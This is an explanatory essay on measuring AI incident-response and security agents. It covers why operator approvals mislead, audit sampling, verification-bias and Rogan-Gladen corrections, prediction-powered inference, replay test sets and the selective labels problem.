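Security teams record more than approval and dismissal, but their grades are also hard to interpret. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Gharib and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that learns from the grades customers' analysts give to security incidents. Across 12 regions, analysts graded an average of 19% of incidents as true positives, 35% as false positives and 46% as benign positives.

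A benign positive is a correct alert about harmless activity, such as a break-in attempt by people hired to test the company's defences. The alerts would be right 19% of the time if only true positives counted as correct, and 65% if benign positives counted too. An agent's measured accuracy depends on the same choice when it correctly reports activity that an analyst then dismisses as authorised.

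Analysts don't always agree on whether an alert is a benign positive, meaning harmless activity, or a false alarm. When Freitas and colleagues compared the system's predictions with analysts' grades in one region, 81% of the mismatches involved benign positives. They blame the lack of a standard definition, which leads to inconsistent grading even within one security team. But benign positive was also the most common grade in that region, so many of the mismatches would have involved it anyway.

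The percentages don't describe all incidents. Freitas and colleagues note that analysts don't grade every type of incident and that grading habits vary widely between teams. They also capped how many similar incidents with the same grade the system could learn from. In the regional data, the share of benign positives ranged from 28% to 70%.

Selective grading can badly distort such figures. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) reports that the alerts its experts graded contained a far higher share of real attacks than alerts in everyday use. In one set of 2,250 graded alerts, 1.4% were malicious. After the researchers weighted each kind of alert by its everyday frequency, the share fell to 0.15%.

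### How consistently analysts grade the same alert

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, gave the same 2,000 past alerts to three analysts at a telecommunications company, without showing them the original grades. One analyst escalated 62% of the alerts for further work, another 24% and the third 17%. Their agreement was no better than chance (average Cohen's kappa of −0.02). If an agent had recommended escalating every alert, its approval rate would have been 62%, 24% or 17%, depending on which analyst graded it.

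Analysts probably disagree less in normal work than they did in the experiment. The sessions lasted about 45 minutes, little more than a second per alert, so the analysts can't have investigated most of the alerts. Pairs of analysts agreed better on two other sets of alerts that the researchers' software had selected, with scores of 0.59 and 0.42. Ghifiardi and Rachman attribute this to the selection, but those sets contained different alerts, which may have been easier to judge.

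Chen and colleagues regard such differences as legitimate when analysts have different information or standards. The telecommunications analysts worked for the same company, so differences between companies can't explain their disagreement, but haste or different personal standards might.

People can disagree about whether an alert is valid even when they share a clear definition. *Moving Metric Detection and Alerting System at eBay* (2020) describes people who received the same definition of a valid alert and judged business data independently. For roughly half of the alerts, at most half of the people who saw the data agreed that there was a valid alert. The eBay team then learned that some analysts wanted an alert only after a problem had lasted three days, because their systems often recovered without help. Such an analyst might dismiss a first-day alert that another would welcome, even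 if both understood the definition.

For one of their datasets, Oliver and colleagues had several experts review each alert and removed the alerts on which the experts disagreed. This makes the remaining grades more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the hardest cases, so an agent's score on the rest may be too high.

### Judging the diagnosis and the action separately

A report can contain a sound investigation and a recommendation that nobody needs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI assistant's drafts with the final reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets at a university. The analysts kept some or all of the text on 91% of the tickets, agreed with the assistant's verdict on 67%, and kept its recommendation on 69%. With a single Approve button, they would have had to combine these judgements into one answer, and the approval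 rate would have depended on which judgement they based it on.

The analysts deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets. In two cases, they agreed that the activity was malicious, but somebody had already disabled the account or the network had already blocked the traffic. Most of the other deletions were on tickets where the assistant was uncertain.

The assistant marked 40 tickets as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of internet connection, which looks suspicious but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no tool for finding it out.

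On only seven tickets, the assistant called an incident malicious and the analyst called it benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the assistant and the other six judgement calls. Four of the six concerned traffic that the firewall had already blocked. But agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. In another draft, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from.

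Banstola and colleagues built the assistant, so they weren't neutral judges of its errors. The analysts also chose which tickets to use it on and saw its drafts before writing their own reports. The study is better evidence of differences in how people judge text, verdicts and actions than of how often the assistant was right.

### Separate buttons for separate reasons

A company could replace Dismiss with four buttons, each of which has a different meaning for the agent's grade:

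| Button | What it shows about the diagnosis | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The operator believes it is false | As a possible error |
| Right, but not wanted | The operator believes it is true | As a probable success, with an unwanted fix |
| Duplicate | Nothing beyond what the earlier finding showed | With the earlier finding |
| No time | Nothing | As a missing verdict |

Counting everything except "Wrong" as correct would be a mistake, because an operator who had no time probably didn't check the diagnosis, and a duplicate of a wrong finding is also wrong.

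The buttons can make dismissals much more useful. Suppose the online shop's agent makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 800 are correct, and operators dismiss 240 of the correct ones and 120 of the wrong ones. With a single button, only a third of the dismissals are of wrong suggestions. Suppose instead that operators can choose "Wrong", and do so for 100 of the 120 wrong suggestions they dismiss and for 20 of the 240 correct ones. Five out of six "Wrong" clicks are then for actual mistakes, and an engineer who wants to improve the agent can read 120 cases instead of 360.

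But the shop can't use the "Wrong" clicks as an error rate. The agent is wrong on 20% of its suggestions, but operators clicked "Wrong" on only 12% because they approved 80 of its mistakes. If operators gave a reason for only a third of their dismissals, that 12% would fall to about 4% without any improvement in the agent.

The unexplained rejections on GitHub suggest that many operators won't give a reason if it's optional. A button takes less effort than a written comment, so the shop might collect more reasons than those projects did, but Mendral's customers rarely pressed even a thumbs button. Requiring a reason can make the answers unreliable, since hospital staff often picked an irrelevant one to get past the screen.

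An extra step can also reduce the number of dismissals the company records. If Approve takes one click and dismissing takes two, some operators will leave the suggestion alone instead of dismissing it. If that happened with 5 of every 20 dismissals, an approval rate of 80% would rise to 84%. Placing the four reasons next to Approve, so that each takes one click, would avoid the extra step, though operators would have more buttons to read.

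The software can record some reasons for dismissal itself. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent that repairs failing tests but withholds its fix if an engineer has already attached one to the task. Such a rule prevents many duplicates, so nobody has to label them. A company can also have the software record that a timer closed a suggestion, or that somebody had already taken the recommended action.

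That leaves fewer questions for the operator. The most important is whether the diagnosis was right, wrong or uncertain, which should be asked separately from whether the operator wanted the fix. A "partly right" option would help too, because the engineers in *Agentic Program Repair* often found partly correct fixes useful for pointing to the right file. The shop could ask these questions after a random fifth of dismissals, which would interrupt people less often than asking every time. If nearly everyone answered, the answers would represent all the dismissals, including those by people who would never have volunteered a reason.

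The company should also test the labels before relying on them. When two researchers in Ehsani and colleagues' study first sorted 50 rejections by reason, their agreement score was 0.55. They discussed the cases they disagreed on, revised the categories and sorted another 50, which brought the score for all 100 to 0.91. Engineers could do the same with a few dozen old dismissals. If they still can't agree on which ones belong under "Wrong" and which under "Right, but not wanted", the totals for those buttons will depend on who clicks them.

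## How a small independent audit can calibrate the record

Even well-designed buttons record only what operators believe. To learn how often they are right, a company has to establish the truth in some cases without relying on the operators' verdicts. A few hundred cases can be enough if the company chooses them properly.

### Running the audit

Suppose the online shop requires a verdict before anyone can close a ticket, and its engineers approve 95% of 10,000 suggestions in a quarter. The shop decides to audit about 200 of them:

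1. When the agent posts a suggestion, software selects it for the audit with a probability of 2%, whatever the operator does with it later. The sample therefore includes approvals and dismissals and, at a company that doesn't force a response, suggestions without a verdict. The software saves the logs for each selected case before they expire and doesn't tell the operator.
2. An experienced engineer who didn't handle the incident works out the cause without seeing the operator's click or the agent's answer.
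3. A second person compares this cause with the agent's, using a standard the shop set beforehand, and marks the suggestion correct or wrong.
4. Only then does the shop look up the clicks.

The second rule is easy to break by accident. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), people checked a language model's verdicts on a form that displayed them, and the paper acknowledges that this causes anchoring.

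Suppose the shop's audit produces these counts:

| | Approved | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 145 | 3 | 148 |
| Wrong | 45 | 7 | 52 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

The agent was right in 148 of the 200 audited cases, or 74%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200), or about 6 percentage points, so the agent's accuracy is probably between 68% and 80%. This interval doesn't depend on the operators' verdicts. Comparing those verdicts with the audit shows that operators approved 98% of the correct suggestions and about 86% of the wrong ones.

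### Why dismissals and complaints make a bad sample

Auditing only dismissed suggestions can find more errors in limited expert time but still miss most of the errors overall. In the shop's audit, 7 of the 10 dismissed suggestions were wrong, compared with 45 of the 190 approved ones. Across all 10,000 suggestions, those rates imply 350 errors among the dismissed suggestions and 2,250 among the approved ones.

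If an audit samples approvals at a lower rate than dismissals, pooling the results without weighting them can overstate how many of the agent's errors operators catch. Suppose reviewers check all 500 dismissals and 190 of the 9,500 approvals, and find 350 errors among the dismissals and 45 among the approvals. The pooled counts suggest that operators caught 350 of 395 errors, or 89%. But the reviewers checked only one in 50 approvals, so the 45 errors they found imply about 2,250 among all approvals, which means operators caught about 13% of the agent's errors.

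Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives the example of a test that detects 80% of sick people and clears 90% of healthy ones. If doctors establish the true condition of everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, the test seems to detect 98% of the sick and clear only 47% of the healthy.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that can be applied to the shop. It calculates the share of errors separately for audited approvals and audited dismissals, then scales each up to the whole record. Since 45 of the 190 audited approvals were wrong, about 2,250 of all 9,500 were, and the catch rate is 350 out of 2,600, or 13%. In a heart test study that Alonzo describes, doctors verified 62.5% of the positive results but only 6.9% of the negative ones, and the correction reduced the estimated share of sick patients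 the test detected from 74% to 24%.

The method assumes that only the verdict influenced which cases the reviewers checked. Approvals that later drew complaints are probably wrong more often than other approvals, so the shop can't use them to represent the rest. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* gives the same warning about patients whom doctors send for further tests partly because of other information about them.

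The correction also becomes unstable when reviewers find very few errors among the approvals they audit. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine 500 people screened for cancer. Scans are normal for 400 of them, and 40 of those 400 have a biopsy anyway. The corrected estimate of the share of cancers the scan detects is 77% if those biopsies find two cancers and 87% if they find one. A company whose agent rarely makes errors would face the same problem if it audited only 40 approvals.

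Reviewers should also investigate approvals as thoroughly as dismissals. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking positive results by a better method than negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. If the shop investigated its dismissals fully but counted an approved fix as correct whenever the alert stopped, it would miss that the rollback was unnecessary.

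### Correcting the approval rate for operators' mistakes

Knowing how operators treat right and wrong suggestions, the shop can try to work backward from an approval rate to the agent's accuracy. Let a be the share of correct suggestions that operators approve, b the share of wrong ones they approve, and p the agent's accuracy. The approval rate q is then:

q = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Subtracting b from both sides gives q − b = (a − b) × p, so:

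p = (q − b) / (a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If q is 0.95, a is 0.98 and b is 0.864, the agent's accuracy is (q − b) / (a − b) = 0.086 / 0.116, or about 74%.

The estimated accuracy is 78% if b is 0.844, but 69% if b is 0.884. A small error in b changes the estimate this much because the formula divides by a − b, which is only 0.116 here.

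The shop doesn't know b that precisely, because its audit included only 52 wrong suggestions, which leaves a margin of error of about 9 points. Cutting that to 2 points would take about 1,100 wrong suggestions, which means auditing more than 4,000 cases. If the shop puts the a and b from its 200 cases into the formula, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 48% to 100%. Counting the correct suggestions in the same audit gave 68% to 80%. The formula's interval is wider because it uses the audit only to learn about the operators and leaves out the direct evidence that 148 suggestions were right.

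When a equals b, the approval rate gives no information about accuracy, and the formula divides by zero. When a and b are close, the formula can give an impossible result. With the rates above, an approval rate of 99% would imply an accuracy of 109%. Such a result suggests chance error in the sample or rates that no longer apply.

Real studies have run into these problems. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated infection rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the test's false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate was estimated from three labelled items, and three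 of the four corrected figures fell below zero.

The formula also requires an approval rate that represents all suggestions. Suppose operators respond to 10% of correct suggestions and 20% of wrong ones, and otherwise behave as before. The formula then gives 59%, which is the true accuracy among suggestions with a verdict but 15 points below the agent's accuracy across all suggestions. If verdicts are missing at random given recorded facts such as the hour, the shop can reweight them before applying the formula. Edwards and colleagues did this to account for 19 survey participants who refused the HIV test, which changed their estimate from 2.4% to 2.5%. If verdicts are missing not at random, the audit has to include suggestions without a verdict.

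### Combining many clicks with a few investigations

A better approach keeps the audit's direct evidence and uses the clicks to refine it. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling. Researchers take an easy measurement on many cases, then a more laborious one on a random subset.

In the shop's audit, 76% of the approved suggestions and 30% of the dismissed ones were correct. The shop can weight these figures by the shares of approvals and dismissals in the whole record:

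0.95 × 76% + 0.05 × 30% = 74%

Weighting by the operators' clicks doesn't change the estimate here, because the audit happened to contain the same share of approvals as the full record. If the random draw had included 20 dismissals instead of 10, reviewers would have found about 72% of the sample correct, and the weighting would have moved the estimate back to 74%. A company with missing verdicts can treat "no verdict" as a third group, as long as the audit includes enough of those cases.

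Machine-learning researchers know a closely related method as prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The cheap measurements are usually a model's predictions, but operators' clicks work the same way. The method starts with the cheap grade for every case and corrects it by its average error in the audit:

estimate = approval rate in the record + (share correct in the audit − approval rate in the audit)

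For the shop, the estimate is 95% + (74% − 95%) = 74%. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians had the same formula in 1976.

The basic version gives the clicks full weight even when they are poor. For the shop, it would be slightly less precise than ignoring the clicks. A later version, PPI++, adds an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = share correct in the audit + λ × (approval rate in the record − approval rate in the audit)

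If λ is 0, the clicks have no effect. The best value for the shop is about 0.46, the difference between the shares of approvals and dismissals that were correct (76% and 30%). With this value, the formula amounts to the weighting above.

How much the clicks help depends on how closely they track correctness. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a rule of thumb: cheap grades reduce the number of expert judgements a study needs by about R², the squared correlation between the two. For clicks, this is:

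R² = p × (1 − p) × (a − b)² / (q × (1 − q))

The table applies the rule to an agent that is right 74% of the time and an audit of 200 cases.

| Correct suggestions approved | Wrong suggestions approved | R² | Margin of error (points) | Equivalent audit without clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 86.4% | 5% | 5.9 | 210 cases |
| 90% | 50% | 19% | 5.5 | 250 cases |
| 98% | 43% | 43% | 4.6 | 350 cases |
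| 95% | 10% | 70% | 3.3 | 670 cases |

Ten thousand clicks are worth about ten extra investigations if operators catch few errors, and more than 400 if they catch nine errors in ten. The shop can't tell which kind of operators it has until it has done the audit.

With a very small audit, the clicks can make the estimate worse, because the shop has to estimate λ from the same few cases. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that for data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert judgements. The threshold is 0.07 for 200 cases and 0.24 for 20, slightly above the correlation of about 0.23 in the table's first row. Clicks don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a company with 20 audited cases should ignore the clicks and use the share of those cases that were correct.

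### Results from AI evaluation

Most recent work on these corrections concerns language models that grade other models' answers. The same mathematics applies to operators, whose verdicts are also easy to collect but sometimes wrong.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen formula and works out when it beats using the same number of human judgements alone. A grader that is equally reliable on right and wrong answers must judge at least 85% of each correctly, and 85% is enough only when about half the answers are right. None of the seven AI judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was reliable enough, but one of those tried on another benchmark was. Operators who approve 86% of wrong suggestions catch only 14% of them, which is far too few for the formula to be the better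 choice.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the corrections on three pairs of models from the same site. They used a random 10% of the human votes to correct an AI judge's grades. In several cases, the 90% interval from the uncorrected grades never contained the true result. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide.

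Each comparison had between 41 and 49 human votes, which alone would give an interval of roughly 24 to 26 points by the usual formula. The AI judges were weak, so using PPI++ to add their several hundred grades did not visibly improve precision.

The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful when the audited cases contain a different mix of right and wrong answers than the record does. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of correct answers in the expert-graded sample from 30% to 70%, while the true share stayed at about 51%. The formula's average error stayed below 1 point, while a rival method that was normally more precise was off by as much as 14 points. A company could therefore measure a and b in drills with a chosen number of seeded errors, provided operators treat the drill suggestions as they treat real ones.

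A company also shouldn't extend an audit just because the early results look bad. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which cases the experts grade, although some newer ones allow for that influence.

### When agents and operators change

An audit describes one agent and one group of operators over one period, so reusing its a and b later is risky. For example, if the agent's accuracy stays at 74% but operators become less careful and catch 5% of errors instead of 13.6%, the approval rate rises from 95% to about 97%. With the old rates, the formula would then estimate the agent's accuracy at 93%.

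A new version of the agent can cause the same problem by writing more persuasive reports. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, a − b was 0.38 with one model's answers and 0.09 with the other's. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models, a comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Mozer shows that PPI is similarly biased if researchers apply one average correction to two groups with different errors, and that collecting more expert judgements doesn't remove the bias.

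Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on a small sample also apply to kinds of cases missing from it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a language model's judgements on 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments using error rates from a much smaller set. That set contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, so the paper describes its assumption about such pairs as "plausible but untested".

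The shop could repeat the audit to see whether b has changed, but 200 cases include only about 50 errors, so two such audits would probably fail to detect even the fall in b from 13.6% to 5%. It is safer to audit about 15 random cases a week and calculate the agent's accuracy directly from the latest 200, because that estimate stays valid however the operators behave. The shop would start a new count whenever the agent changes.

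### When reviewers disagree or can't tell

All of these methods treat the reviewers' answer as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers agree or have a rule for settling disputes. But Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier may not exist, or may cost too much.

Reviewers' mistakes distort an agent's score more as the agent improves. If reviewers misjudge 5% of right suggestions and 5% of wrong ones, an agent that is right 74% of the time will score about 72%. An agent that is right 95% of the time will score about 90%, so its error rate will appear nearly twice as high as it is.

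The shop can check how reliable its reviewers are by having two of them separately investigate the same 40 random cases and a third settle any differences. It should look at why they differed. If one reviewer blames a locked table and another blames the reporting job that locked it, they agree on the facts, and the shop needs a clearer standard for how far back a diagnosis must trace the cause. If they name unrelated causes, at least one of them is wrong. Analysts can reasonably disagree about which security alerts deserve attention, so the shop may have to report the agent's accuracy on those alerts under each standard.

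If enough reviewers judge each case, their error rates can be estimated without knowing the truth. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews this approach. Two reviewers aren't enough. Their right-or-wrong judgements can form four combinations, and the shares of cases in each provide only three independent numbers because they add up to one. There are five unknowns: two error rates for each reviewer and the agent's accuracy. Three reviewers provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. But the calculation works only if reviewers make their mistakes independently, and three engineers who all lack the same log will probably make the same mistake.

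Hindsight can help reviewers find the cause of an incident. Someone investigating the shop's first outage can see that the failures returned a week later with the old version still in place. But knowing how an incident ended can also mislead. Before the second outage, a reviewer would have seen that the failures stopped after the rollback and might have blamed the deployment, as the engineer did. To guard against this, the shop can ask reviewers for evidence that fits their chosen cause but not the main alternatives. It should also avoid using the audit to judge the engineer, because a cause that is obvious a week later may have been impossible to see at 3 a.m.

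Some causes will remain unknown even with saved logs, so reviewers need an "undetermined" option. The shop should calculate accuracy twice, counting those cases first as correct and then as wrong, as in a follow-up of missing verdicts.

### How many cases to audit

At three hours per case, auditing 200 suggestions takes 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one engineer. Failed builds may take much less time to audit than outages, but few companies could audit that many suggestions for every agent every month.

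A smaller audit can be enough to reject an agent. Suppose the shop requires 90% accuracy before the agent may act alone, and reviewers find 37 of 50 suggestions correct. The 95% interval runs from about 60% to 85%, so the agent clearly fails. The same 50 cases are too few to show whether its accuracy is closer to 70% or 80%.

Showing that an agent is very reliable requires reviewing more cases. If reviewers find no errors in n cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 3/n. The shop would need 60 correct suggestions in a row to conclude that the agent is wrong at most 5% of the time, or 300 to lower that limit to 1%.

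Even 200 cases will usually miss rare kinds of error. A mistake that the agent makes once in 1,000 suggestions has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. The estimates for individual services will also be imprecise. If the shop runs 20 services, each contributes about ten cases, with a margin of error of about 27 points. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) describes a way to use expert judgements from related tasks to improve the estimate for each one, which could help if operators make similar mistakes across services.

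A simple random sample also gives a trivial build failure the same chance of selection as an outage that stops customers from paying. If the shop cares more about payments, it can sample payment incidents at 20% instead of 2% and report the agent's accuracy on them separately. To calculate the agent's overall accuracy, it has to give each payment incident one-tenth the weight of the others.

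## Whether other evidence can replace the operator's verdict

Auditing 200 outages can take one engineer months, so companies also look for evidence that is faster to collect and doesn't depend on operators' verdicts. They can replay old incidents, have the agent investigate again, watch what happens after a fix, study how operators behave, or ask another AI to grade the agent.

### Replaying old incidents

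Datadog tests its agent on a large collection of past incidents. Barton explains that the company needed this because a change that improved the agent in one area could make it worse in another. In one case, engineers gave the agent the name of the affected service at the start of each investigation. The change worked in a handful of tests, but it also pulled in irrelevant data that made other investigations worse. Nobody noticed until the agent had missed the causes of many incidents inside the company.

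Each test case pairs the root cause, which the agent never sees, with a snapshot of the signals available at the time, including where to find memory measurements, logs and deployment records. The original data expire, so the platform preserves their structure and rebuilds the situation as a simulated environment. The agent investigates inside it, and the platform scores the agent's conclusion against the stored cause. The platform also scores how deeply the agent looked and whether it found useful evidence. Datadog runs tens of thousands of cases a week.

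Datadog's first snapshots contained only signals connected to the root cause, which made the agent look more accurate than it was in real investigations. Datadog then added unrelated components, such as those that belonged to the same team or had a similar name. It had to discard many old cases and regenerate them with more data. The pass rate fell by roughly 11% and the number of cases by 35%. The added components may not explain the whole fall in the pass rate, because the set of incidents also changed. If the lost cases were easier than average, the rate would have fallen anyway.

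No operator takes part in a replay, so a tired engineer can't approve a wrong answer. Two versions of the agent also face the same incidents. But operators' mistakes can still affect the score through the stored causes.

### Where the stored causes come from

Datadog's engineers first labelled incidents by hand. The company then began building cases from customers' feedback on the agent's investigations, which produced labels about ten times as fast. This method leaves out incidents without feedback, and Datadog also searches negative feedback for especially hard cases. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting pass rate doesn't show how often the agent is right in everyday use.

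Selection can also make a new agent look better than it is. Suppose the online shop builds a test set from 180 investigations with a thumbs rating. The old agent got 80 of them right and 100 wrong, so if it repeats its answers, it passes 44% of the tests. A new agent that is also right 80% of the time overall, but makes unrelated mistakes, would pass about 80%.

Datadog's agent also helps write the answers. It turns a vague complaint in the customer's feedback, such as "it was slow", into a precise statement about one service, then builds a chain of causes from the alert to the fault. Reviewers check and refine this draft instead of working out the cause themselves. The change cut validation time by more than 95% in a week. Datadog has since reduced human involvement further and sends cases with low confidence scores to a reviewer. A wrong answer with a high score could therefore enter the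 collection unreviewed, especially if the customer had approved the wrong diagnosis.

This is a form of incorporation bias, which favours the old agent, while selecting cases that agent failed puts it at a disadvantage. The two biases may partly cancel, but a company can't assume they will.

The snapshot can make a wrong label harder to detect. Datadog uses the chain of causes to decide which related components to include in it. If the shop's first outage became a test case with the deployment labeled as the cause, the snapshot might leave out the reporting job that locked the table. A better agent would then have no way to find the true cause.

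Barton reports that Datadog ran several "alignment studies" with human judges to make sure the derived causes were accurate, but gives no figures. Such studies can show whether people accept the agent's causes. They are much stronger evidence if the judges work out the causes before seeing the agent's, and Barton doesn't say whether these judges did. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the incidents are typical.

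Resolve AI's *How do you evaluate an AI agent that investigates production systems?* reports that often nobody establishes an incident's cause. Incidents without an established cause can't become test cases, so the collection probably leaves out many of the hardest ones.

Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues explain in *AI in SRE* that Google ranks its labels by quality. Automatic rules produce bronze labels, human experts verify gold ones, and programs produce silver ones that Google calibrates against the gold. Experts review a varied sample of incidents, which lets the company estimate how far the agent's measured precision is from its true precision. This review works much like an audit of operator verdicts.

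But some of Google's gold labels start with an on-call engineer's answer. When the engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which actions they took, and they accept, change or reject the suggestion. Engineers should find this easier than judging a diagnosis, because they know what they did. But their answers don't establish the cause. The shop's engineer, for example, would correctly confirm the rollback, and a later agent could then earn a point for recommending it.

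### Asking the agent to investigate again

Mendral's system reopened investigations 8,523 times in 60 days, while users asked for 94 reassessments. The system reopens an investigation automatically when a failure recurs, a related incident appears or enough time passes. Alba counts these as new investigations, not grades, and doesn't report how many changed the diagnosis.

A second look can add a comparison that the first one lacked. Mendral's agent, for example, found the same import errors in jobs that passed. Errors that appear in every job can still cause a failure in combination with something else, but here the script caught them and kept running. Mendral now instructs its agent to compare failed jobs with passing ones, and on a rerun the agent correctly blamed the lost connection to the machine.

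In another case, the agent was 97% confident that a team had forgotten to rename part of its code. Eight days later, the agent reinvestigated and found that the renaming existed only in an unfinished draft and that the tests were failing with a different error. By then, an engineer on the team had dismissed the original finding as invalid. If the agent could see that dismissal, its change of mind wasn't independent evidence that the engineer was right.

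A changed diagnosis doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. Suppose an agent diagnoses each of 100 incidents twice, independently, and is right 80% of the time on each attempt. The second attempt will replace about 16 right diagnoses with wrong ones, 16 wrong diagnoses with right ones, and up to 4 wrong diagnoses with different wrong ones. If all 4 change, the original was wrong in 20 of the 36 changed cases. If new evidence makes the second attempt right 90% of the time, the original was wrong in 20 of 28. The two diagnoses may also be compatible, with the second tracing the same fault further back.

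An unchanged diagnosis can be wrong too. The same agent reading the same logs is likely to repeat its mistake, so the shop should give more weight to a reinvestigation that found new facts than to one that only reached the same conclusion.

### What happens after a fix

The shop learned of its mistake because the outage came back. But the reporting job ran once a week, so a company that checked for repeat outages for only three days would have counted the rollback as a success.

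Failures also return after correct diagnoses, so a repeat is evidence against a diagnosis only if somebody applied the fix it called for. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) examined a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service and found that those with the same or similar causes often recurred within a short period, partly because underlying weaknesses remained. In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024), 18.8% of incidents closely matched an earlier one.

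For code, researchers can check whether developers later repair or remove what an agent wrote. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories and found that developers changed agents' code about as often as human-written code overall, but made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, 46% more often to agents' code. A count of all later changes would have missed this difference, because developers also change sound code to add features.

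Even the direction of such results can depend on the method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code and compared many defensible ways of measuring how long they lasted. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that developers changed code by the agent Devin sooner than human code. Only 3 did once the researchers accounted for one commit often changing many lines in the same repository, which was no more than they found after shuffling the labels at random.

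The shop would face the same problem if a single faulty deployment produced 40 alerts and the agent got them all wrong. The 40 wrong suggestions would be closer to one piece of evidence about the agent than to 40.

Time to resolution is even harder to interpret. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, uses simulations to show that average recovery times are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends, because a single long outage can dominate them. If the shop has 20 incidents of 20 minutes each and one of ten hours, the average is about 48 minutes, compared with 20 minutes without the long one.

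A large randomised comparison can overcome some of this variation. Google found that showing engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause shortened the average time to mitigation by 10%, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit the company's scale for making such tests possible. This is good evidence that the hypotheses help, but it doesn't show what share of them were true, since a wrong hypothesis may still lead engineers to useful evidence or prompt a rollback that happens to work.

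### Outcomes that nobody can see

When operators dismiss a fix, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. *The Selective Labels Problem* names this problem and illustrates it with bail, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether they would return for trial.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes a lender that wanted to test an AI on old loan applications. Repayment records existed only for loans that officers had granted. The lender could therefore check whether the AI was too cautious when it would have refused one of those loans, but not whether it was too generous when it would have granted a loan that an officer had refused.

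The shop can calculate how much the dismissed fixes could change its agent's success rate. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 fixes and operators apply 700, of which 630 work. The success rate among applied fixes is 90%. Across all 1,000, it could be from 63%, if none of the 300 dismissed fixes would have worked, to 93%, if they all would have. Operators may have rejected the bad fixes, or they may have rejected good ones because they preferred their own, as Mendral's customer did.

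Outcomes can mislead even when operators follow the suggestion. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes selective labels from the related problem that people see only the outcome of the decision they took. The shop saw the failures stop after the rollback but couldn't see that they would have stopped anyway.

In some medical cases, the missing outcome can never be known. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, often because doctors had withdrawn life support. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery. Prediction models that ranked the known cases about equally well could give very different probabilities for the unknown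 ones. Shen and colleagues also warn that counting every unknown case as a failure mostly teaches a model when doctors stop treatment. Similarly, an incident agent trained to treat every dismissed fix as wrong would learn which fixes operators dismiss.

Diagnoses are easier to check than proposed fixes, because a reviewer can still investigate the outage if the logs were kept. The selective labels problem is therefore a good reason to audit dismissed diagnoses, but it is harder to overcome when the company wants to know whether a dismissed fix would have worked.

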